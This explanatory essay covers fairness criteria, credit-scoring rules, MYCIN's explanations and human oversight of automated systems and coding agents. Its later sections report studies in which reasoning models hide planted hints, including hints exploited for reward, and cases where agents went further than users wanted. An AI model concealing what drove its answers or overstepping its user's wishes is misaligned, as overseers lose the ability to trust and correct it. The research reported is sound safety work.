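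The program's developers could raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 while keeping the true positive rate at 0.8, but the program would then wrongly flag 160 people, and only half of the flags in that group would be right. This version satisfies equalised odds, which Petersen and Novick wrongly thought required equal base rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. Its two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, correspond to Darlington's.

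The newer results only partly repeat earlier work. Thorndike, Darlington and others already knew that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and Darlington had identified the exceptions. But Chouldechova's formula describes errors in yes-or-no decisions and doesn't require normally distributed data, so it covers cases that Darlington's correlations don't.

### What credit scoring added

The psychologists mostly asked whether a prediction was fair. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also had a standard for whether a scoring system was a sound prediction at all. According to BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, its drafters wrote this standard specifically to control how a lender may count an applicant's age. To meet the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a lender's system must:

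- use data that compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period;
- have the purpose of judging creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests;
- rest on accepted statistical principles, both in its development and in its validation;
- go through periodic revalidation, with adjustments to keep it predictive.

A lender may buy a system from someone else but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A system that fails no longer counts as statistically sound for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere. Any method of evaluating applicants that isn't statistically sound counts as "judgmental". A separate requirement like this is useful because Cleary's definition would let a very weak test pass as long as its errors were even across groups.

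Credit scoring also shows why some fairness definitions are much easier to check than others. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 100 of 200 applicants and 80 of them repay, so its PPV is 0.8. Its TPR depends on how many of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid, which it doesn't know. If 20 would have, the TPR is 80 out of 100, or 0.8, but if 80 would have, it is 80 out of 160, or 0.5. The lender can therefore check Linn's definition from its own records, but to check Cole's it has to guess how many refused applicants would have repaid. The regulation's call for data on noncreditworthy applicants doesn't solve this, because borrowers who defaulted may not resemble applicants who were refused.

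A lender can reduce the problem by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off, though it will probably lose money on some of them. Hiring and college admissions have the same problem. Cleary, for example, could compare test scores with college grades only for admitted students.

### Disparate impact and its removal from the credit rule

Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a neutral rule does to a protected group. Some laws forbid it unless it is justified. The US Supreme Court developed the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about job requirements that disproportionately excluded black workers. From 1977, regulators explicitly applied the idea to credit, naming *Griggs* in Regulation B as the model for an "effects test" in lending. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center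 (NCLC), reproduces the wording. The NCLC represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits described below. Under the test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by means with less disparate impact.

The effects test starts with a measurement close to independence and adds a demand for reasons. In hiring, a federal rule of thumb compares selection rates and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning. If the worked example above described a hiring test, the employer would select 50% of one group and 20% of the other, a ratio of 0.4. The employer would have to justify the test even though its PPV and TPR were equal for both groups. The law specifies who must give reasons and when, and the psychologists never agreed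 on anything comparable, but it doesn't settle which definition of fairness is correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule of 22 April 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency says the change brings the regulation into line with the statute, which it now reads as not recognising disparate impact. The NCLC disagrees, citing 50 years of consistent interpretation. Under the new wording, a lender using a neutral factor breaks the rule only if the factor is a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people. The rule therefore does not cover a lender whose model harms a group by accident, as National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* noted.

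The change took effect on 21 July 2026 and was still in force in early December. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including SolasAI, a company that tests models for disparities, had sued in Washington, D.C., in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

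Other federal agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But borrowers can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Lenders can measure disparities as easily as before, but Regulation B no longer gives them a reason to look for a less discriminatory model.

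### Language models and agents

If a lender has a language model score loan applications, most of the older work applies directly, because there are still groups, scores, decisions and eventually repayments, at least from approved applicants. Under Regulation B's definition of a sound scoring system, a model that learned from general text rather than from a comparison of past applicants would probably count as a judgmental system, however fluent its explanations, unless the lender developed and validated it on credit data.

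In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Jacy Reese Anthis and co-authors argued that group criteria don't carry over to general-purpose models. Cole's definition, for example, is hard to apply to an assistant that drafts letters, plans holidays and answers medical questions. It requires a list of people who "would succeed", but these tasks have no common outcome that counts as success. There is also no fixed population with known base rates, and a good result for holiday plans is little evidence about medical answers.

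If fairness belongs to the use of a test, as Thorndike argued in 1971, then nobody should expect to certify a general-purpose model as fair once and for all, but auditors can still examine particular uses. A personal agent has so many uses that somebody has to decide which ones to examine.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to study bias systematically across everyday life. They focused on personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can shop, book travel and send messages for a user. They paired each of 268 activities from an official American time-use survey with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then role-played 20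 invented people from each group and chose an option as each person.

Alexander and colleagues measured the gap between the group most likely to choose an option and the group least likely to choose it. If 18 of 20 people in one group and 8 of 20 in another chose to call the nurse, the gap would be 0.5. This measure, called the demographic parity difference, tests for independence and so descends from Darlington's fourth criterion. The researchers found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap, across all 17 of the survey's main categories. In 20 situations with a choice between a formal and an informal channel, simulated Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for simulated white, black and Asian people. For instance, they were more likely to text a childcare provider than to book through its website.

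These 506 cases don't show how common such bias is. Alexander and colleagues were looking for it, and they could have the model replace a situation up to three times if it produced no significant gap. They didn't correct their significance tests for the repeated attempts. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the total, because with four attempts at a 5% threshold, at most about 150 of the 804 pairings should show a significant gap if the groups never really differed.

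The meaning of a gap between groups is less clear. Nobody knows which option was right for each invented person, which rules out definitions based on separation or sufficiency and leaves only independence. Independence is a demanding standard for a personal assistant, since real groups may differ in what they prefer. A lending model may refuse credit to people who would repay, while an agent acting for its own user can do harm by following a stereotype of the user's group when that user wants something else. To measure this second harm, a researcher would have to compare the agent's choices with those of the real people it represents.

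Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. Participants compared pairs drawn from 306 of the 506 cases, making 8,010 choices in total. The size of the gap influenced them less than whether everyone in a group had made the same choice, which they saw as a clear sign of stereotyping. Cole and Zieky had regretted that test specialists and the public often disagreed about fairness, and Hutchinson and Mitchell advised computer scientists to pay attention to public concerns. This study is a reason for some caution about that advice. In one case, simulated women were more likely than simulated men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another thought it was realistic.

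## Medical expert systems, explanations and success in tests

Fairness measures summarise how a system treats many people, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice about one patient needs the reasons for that advice. MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised on antibiotics. Its builders expected doctors to reject advice they couldn't examine, so they made the program able to answer questions about its reasoning. MYCIN also did very well when they tested its advice against that of specialists, but it never went into routine use.

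### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal to the facts it needed. Two invented rules, much simpler than the real ones, are enough to show how:

- Rule 1: if the wound is red and the patient had surgery in the past month, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that the wound is infected.
- Rule 2: if the wound is infected and the patient is not allergic to penicillin, recommend penicillin.

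The program's goal is to choose a drug, so it tries Rule 2. That rule depends on whether the wound is infected, so the program turns to Rule 1 and asks the doctor whether the wound is red. The doctor types "yes", and the program asks whether the patient had surgery in the past month.

Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. The program then shows that it is checking whether the wound is infected, that the wound is already recorded as red, and that recent surgery would meet the last condition of Rule 1. Typing WHY again moves the explanation one step up the chain, to Rule 2 and the choice of drug. The doctor can also type HOW to see why the wound is recorded as red, and the program shows that the doctor entered this. For a fact it had inferred, it would show the rule it used.

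MYCIN could do this because it kept a record as it ran. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues described a "history tree" with an entry for each goal. Each entry showed whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, and which condition had made a rule fail. The rules combined 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into readable sentences. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion by finding the rules that would have led to it and showing what had blocked them.

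### What the rules left out

William Clancey discovered the limits of this method while trying to turn MYCIN into a program for teaching medical students. One of MYCIN's rules was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) pointed out that MYCIN could state this rule but not justify it. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain this information because the program could give the right advice without it. But a doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for example if a child has a deadly infection and no other suitable drug is available.

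Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical evidence. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. Whoever wrote the rule had included the age condition because children are presumably not alcoholics, but the rule didn't distinguish this condition from the medical ones. The order of MYCIN's questions could also be arbitrary. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number.

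Adding the missing reasons was hard. Doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, and any reason can be broken down into finer ones until it becomes a matter of chemistry. Clancey thought that a good explanation connects a rule to something the listener already understands, and to demonstrate this wrote a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain, as steps in the course of an infection. In its explanation, alcoholism matters because it lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

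William Swartout found a similar gap in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. A trace of the program's steps was enough to answer some of these, such as how it had calculated a target, but not one user's question about why temporarily reducing the dose was a good idea. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such programs to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

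Swartout solved this by recording the reasons while building the program. XPLAIN started with medical facts, such as the effect of high blood calcium on the heart, and general methods, such as checking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug. It combined these to generate the digitalis advisor and recorded how each part came about. Its explanations drew on this record, so they could give reasons while still describing the code that produced the advice.

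Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, separated the two. They argued that a trace is far more useful to engineers maintaining a system than to its users. In their approach, the expert system reaches its conclusion as usual, and then a separate process constructs an argument from the facts of the case to that conclusion. With the invented rules above, the user might read that redness soon after surgery suggests infection and that penicillin kills the bacteria that usually cause it. The point about bacteria appears in neither rule. This explanation is probably better for a doctor, but it no longer reports what the program did. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warned that justifications can be deceptive if their purpose is to make users believe a result.

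### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. "Reasoning models" have had extra training to do this at length. These steps look a lot like MYCIN's trace, and safety researchers hope to read them for signs of bad logic, bias or deception.

MYCIN's trace recorded the computation that produced its advice, while a language model's reasoning is just more text that the model has produced. That text can influence the answer, because the model generates each word based on the earlier ones, but so can factors that never appear in the text.

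*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with planted hints that pointed to a particular answer. The six types of hint included a suggestion from the user and information the model wasn't supposed to have. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

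Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six types, a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for suggestions from the user (53.9%). Young had expected them to be lowest for hints hidden in metadata or in the code for grading answers.

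These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The wide gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but small differences between models or studies mean little. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

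Reasoning models usually produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, reports that words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a user who sees only the answer will miss a lot. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a keyword search also counts texts that mention the hint without acknowledging its influence, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

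Incomplete reasoning could still be useful for safety if it tends to reveal the most important influences, though the evidence is mixed. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, which is encouraging if the main aim is to detect harmful influences. But Chen and co-authors studied models that exploit hints for reward, which a monitor should catch. They found that when training led a model to do this, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

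MYCIN could show exactly which rules it had used but not why they were good rules. Language models have nearly the opposite weakness. A model can readily give the medical reason for avoiding tetracycline in young children, but that doesn't show that the reason determined its advice. This matters wherever the law entitles people to the actual reasons for a decision. Wick and Thompson's explainer is a closer precedent for language models than MYCIN is, though they separated explanation from reasoning on purpose and could compare the explanation with the expert system's real reasoning trace.

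A newer method by Lyu and co-authors, which Young describes, partly restores what MYCIN had. A language model translates a question into a formal program, and running the program produces the answer. The program accurately shows how the system got from the translated question to the answer, but not why the model translated the question as it did. The method also doesn't work for questions that nobody can express as a program, which probably include much of what people ask chatbots.

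### How much explainable AI used the older work

"Explainable AI" became a popular label in the late 2010s, mostly for work on explaining neural networks. Mueller and colleagues wrote their review for a programme of that name at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They divided explanation systems into three generations. First-generation systems, such as MYCIN, date from the 1970s and early 1980s and mainly replayed their rules. Second-generation systems, from the mid-1980s onwards, tried to adapt explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, often to teach. An "Explainability Winter" with little new research then lasted about two decades, until interest in neural networks produced a third generation in the mid-2010s.

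According to Mueller and colleagues, this third generation took many of the same approaches as the first, concentrating on exposing the system's inner workings. It also had a harder task. Experts had supplied most of MYCIN's rules, so other experts could understand them, but nobody wrote the patterns inside a neural network. Mueller and colleagues therefore thought newer systems might struggle to match even the explanations researchers had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

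This suggests that many researchers didn't build on the second generation, but it doesn't prove that they hadn't heard of it. They may have known that explanations should suit the user but needed first to find out what a neural network was doing. Clancey, who co-wrote the review, knew the early systems unusually well and perhaps had a reason to stress their importance.

Other reviews drew on the older work. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched for recent phrases such as "interpretable machine learning" and then followed the references in the papers they found. Their collection of about 350 papers included a few from the 1970s and 1980s, starting with work on a program to help doctors make diagnoses. They probably found these through the references, since the older papers didn't use the newer phrases. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations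 of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, took some of their requirements for a good explanation directly from Swartout and Johanna Moore, including the use of terms familiar to the user.

Treating a few reviews as typical of the field would be too generous, because people who write reviews look for older work and people who build new methods often don't. Young's discussion of related work, for example, covers language models but not expert systems. That omission probably mattered little, because MYCIN's builders never had to ask whether its trace matched its computation.

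### Good advice that nobody used

MYCIN's builders wanted it to explain itself so that doctors would accept its advice, but they also had to show that the advice was good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues published the best-known test in 1979, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. For each case, the researchers collected recommendations from MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student, and added the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the recommendations without knowing who had made them or that any came from a computer.

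| Source of the recommendations | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable cause went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident (doctor in training) | 45% | 3 | 1 |
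| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best of the five specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN's 65%. The test had just ten cases, so it is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. Disagreement among the judges helps explain why even MYCIN's score was low. In one case, most of them agreed with its choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two found it unacceptable. The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable cause, but often by prescribing more drugs than necessary.

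The test left out much of what using MYCIN would involve. The researchers gave the program a prepared summary of each case, so busy doctors didn't have to supply the facts. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether doctors would accept the program or how it would affect patients, and that questions of cost and law remained.

MYCIN's builders intended to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book about the project, gives several reasons. A consultation usually required typed answers to 50 or 60 questions, even though other computers in the building already held some of the information. Doctors couldn't volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the right question. MYCIN also needed expensive computers and covered only a few kinds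 of infection, so phoning a specialist was easier. Mueller and colleagues add that a consultation took 20 minutes and that the wards had no terminals.

Funding was another problem, because after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health the builders could get money only for the AI side of the research. They had thought that an important medical problem and a program that solved it well would be enough, but they later called this naive and wrote, "Acceptability is different from high performance".

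Doctors wanted programs that could explain themselves, but that ability wasn't enough either. Mueller and colleagues mention a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical program might have, in which explaining its decisions came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came 14th. MYCIN could explain its decisions, at least in terms of its rules, but that didn't make it quicker to use.

The team had more success with ONCOCIN, a later program for cancer treatment. Doctors entered data on a form they already used, with a special keypad instead of a full keyboard. The team also tried having doctors state their own plan first, so that the program would interrupt only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

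### People and language models together

Researchers still use tests much like MYCIN's. In 2026, *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* examined an AI system's advice on antibiotics for urinary infections in Lima, Peru. Doctors agreed with its main recommendation about half the time. When they disagreed, a blinded panel preferred the system's recommendation in most cases. The study doesn't claim the system is better overall, and it calls for trials that measure what happens to patients. The lack of such trials was also the main gap in the evidence on MYCIN 47 years earlier.

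In a randomised study by Bean and co-authors, people who used a language model for help with medical problems did far worse than the models did alone. A model's high score was therefore a poor guide to how well its users would do, which matters to anyone regulating medical software based on such scores.

One likely reason is that a model tested alone receives a complete written case, much as MYCIN did in 1979. A person with symptoms has to decide which ones to mention, then understand the reply and decide whether to follow it. MYCIN avoided part of this problem by prompting doctors for every fact its rules treated as relevant. Doctors found that tedious, but they didn't have to know in advance what mattered. A chatbot lets people describe a problem in their own words, which is much more convenient but makes it easier to leave out something important. A chatbot that prompted users for more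 information might do better, but it could also lose them, as MYCIN did.

The two cases support the same lesson, but the systems failed at different points. Doctors didn't adopt MYCIN, so nobody learned whether they would have treated patients better with it. Bean and co-authors gave people a working system and measured how well they did with it. Mueller and colleagues had recommended this kind of test in 2019, urging researchers to evaluate the person and the machine together as well as separately.

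## Human oversight, from control rooms to approving an agent's actions

MYCIN only gave advice, so a doctor always decided whether to follow it. In process plants and cockpits of the same period, automatic systems acted on their own while a person watched for trouble. Many rules for AI still rely on a person in one of these roles, such as a doctor who reviews a program's recommendation or a programmer who approves an agent's commands. Decades before language models existed, psychologists had found reasons to doubt that people do these jobs well.

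### Bainbridge's ironies

An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to automate as much of their work as possible. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this leaves operators with the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both of these jobs harder.

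Taking over from an automated system requires skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. But an operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

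Operators' knowledge of a plant fades too if they rarely use it. They learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there isn't time for that in an emergency.

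Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can monitor something for only about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace them, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working, and people don't pay close attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

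Oversight is also difficult if the computer is better than the operator at the job. Bainbridge called the operator's role in this case "an impossible task". The computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should overrule it.

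Bainbridge suggested some partial remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method is more efficient. The system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

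The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the original by November 2016 and judged that the problems remained unresolved.

### Missed signals and misplaced trust

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied attention in Britain in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one every second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Bainbridge therefore overstated the result in calling sustained attention impossible, since people still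 caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. That rate would still be a poor safeguard in a plant where one missed signal could cause an accident.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a different problem because it can affect people who are fully alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who did flight-like tasks on a computer. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to events that needed a response. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students also had gauges that were always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded only about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. The same researchers had already found both kinds of error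 among professional pilots.

Being involved in the work seems to help people notice failures. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators were better at this when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

### Rules that rely on a human check

In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, published a draft policy on which computer products could skip steps such as notifying the agency before sale. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the exempt products included those that allowed "competent human intervention", and a 1989 draft repeated this. In *Genetic database software as medical devices*, Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) connected this exception, which covered expert systems, with the later 21st Century Cures Act. They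 wrote that complex algorithms erode the exception; a doctor can do little to correct a calculation that nobody can follow.

The Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that its makers intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't mainly rely on the software. This is a better test than the one from 1987, because a doctor who is free to reject advice may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Clancey found this problem with MYCIN, which could display its rule about tetracycline but not the reason for it.

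The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how the agency applies the four conditions. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and what information about the patient is missing or uncertain. Software for urgent decisions fails the review condition because a professional probably wouldn't have time to check its advice. The guidance also cites automation bias as a reason, since people may follow bad advice or fail to act because no advice appeared.

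The FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions. A modern successor to MYCIN could therefore reach doctors without FDA review, largely because a doctor would be there to check it.

The weakness of this approach is that the legal test depends on what the software is meant to make possible, whether or not doctors do it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it doesn't generally ask them to show that doctors notice wrong recommendations. The students in the 1999 experiment often followed the aid even though they had reliable gauges in front of them. Lack of time makes automation bias worse, but people may not check even when they have enough time.

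Products that the FDA does regulate often come with a similar assumption. In *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software*, Friedman collected official statements of what such devices are for and found wording since 2014 that leaves the decision to the clinician. One intensive care product's predictions are described as "for reference only". Such wording makes clear that the clinician is responsible but doesn't help them spot a bad prediction.

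### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined this reliance on people in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence doesn't support what these policies require of people, because officials and other users often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and may overrule it when it is right.

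Green's second objection was that an ineffective check can be worse than none. An agency might hesitate to buy a questionable algorithm if it had to defend the algorithm's decisions. But if an official has the final say, the agency can present the algorithm as advice and blame the official when something goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues also noticed blame shifting to the human user in this way.

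Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agencies propose. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This is stricter than asking whether a person can intervene, because the agency must show that intervention works. It would also be slower and more expensive, and Green's evidence doesn't show that human review fails everywhere. An official who catches one in five wrongful refusals of benefits still helps the people whose cases get corrected, but that help doesn't justify using a system that would otherwise be unacceptable.

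### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Wu and colleagues had raised the same concern about permission requests from agents in general.

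In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and everything else goes ahead without a prompt. As evidence for the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were by then approving 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

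Users could have approved 97% of commands while paying attention. If 99% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would have approved 99% of them. The contrast with plans suggests inattention more strongly, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they spotted a danger. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

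Anthropic tested whether people approving an agent's commands would catch a dangerous one. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

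Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out all four combinations:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People added very little to the automated check. Of the 116 commands it missed, the testers caught only six, or about 5%. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The commands that the check missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise.

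The drop from 17% to 5% resembles Mackworth's result, but Mackworth's watchers caught about 85% of signals in the first half-hour, while the testers caught less than a fifth of the dangerous commands even early on. So fatigue can't be the main reason the testers missed them. The watchers knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers were trying to finish a task that the prompts kept interrupting. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command's timing was random, so part of the drop could reflect differences between people who had short and long sessions.

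Developers may also do better than this in their normal work. The testers weren't risking their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the study compared people who hadn't been told to look for danger with a program built only to look for it. Still, only a very large error could explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

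False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for this study. It reported that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff that should have gone ahead. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% is imprecise because there were so few cases, but it suggests that real overreach may be harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command in a test.

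The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

### How developers oversee agents

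Approving commands is only part of how people supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Beforehand, the developers set limits, wrote standing instructions and agreed on a plan with the agent, often splitting a large task into pieces small enough to test. Afterwards, they reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never actively looked at its reasoning.

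Supervising a coding agent avoids part of the problem that Bainbridge described. A chemical plant or an aircraft in flight keeps going while the operator thinks, but a coding agent can stop and wait, and a developer can usually undo a change to a file. Supervisors therefore often don't need to stay alert for hours and can check finished work when they are ready. This advantage disappears if the agent does something that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

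Reviewing the finished work is also difficult. One developer spent a long time making a very small change, such as a different font size, because the agent had written the code and the developer understood it only superficially. This is close to Bainbridge's point about operators who must take over a process they haven't been running. An agent asked to fix one mistake may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

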